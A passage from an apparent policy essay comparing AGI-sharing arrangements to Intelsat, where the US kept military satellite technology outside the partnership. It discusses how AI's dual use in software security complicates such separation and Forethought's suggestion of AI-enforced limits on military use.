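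But the United States kept its most sensitive satellite technology outside the partnership. Its armed forces built their own classified systems, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. This separation lowered *s* and made the rest of the technology easier to share. It would be harder to achieve with AGI, because a model that can find flaws in an ally's software to repair them can also find them for an attack. Forethought suggests that AI might one day monitor how people use a shared model and keep it out of military work, but leaves open whether anyone could enforce such a commitment against a member that had already gained a decisive advantage.
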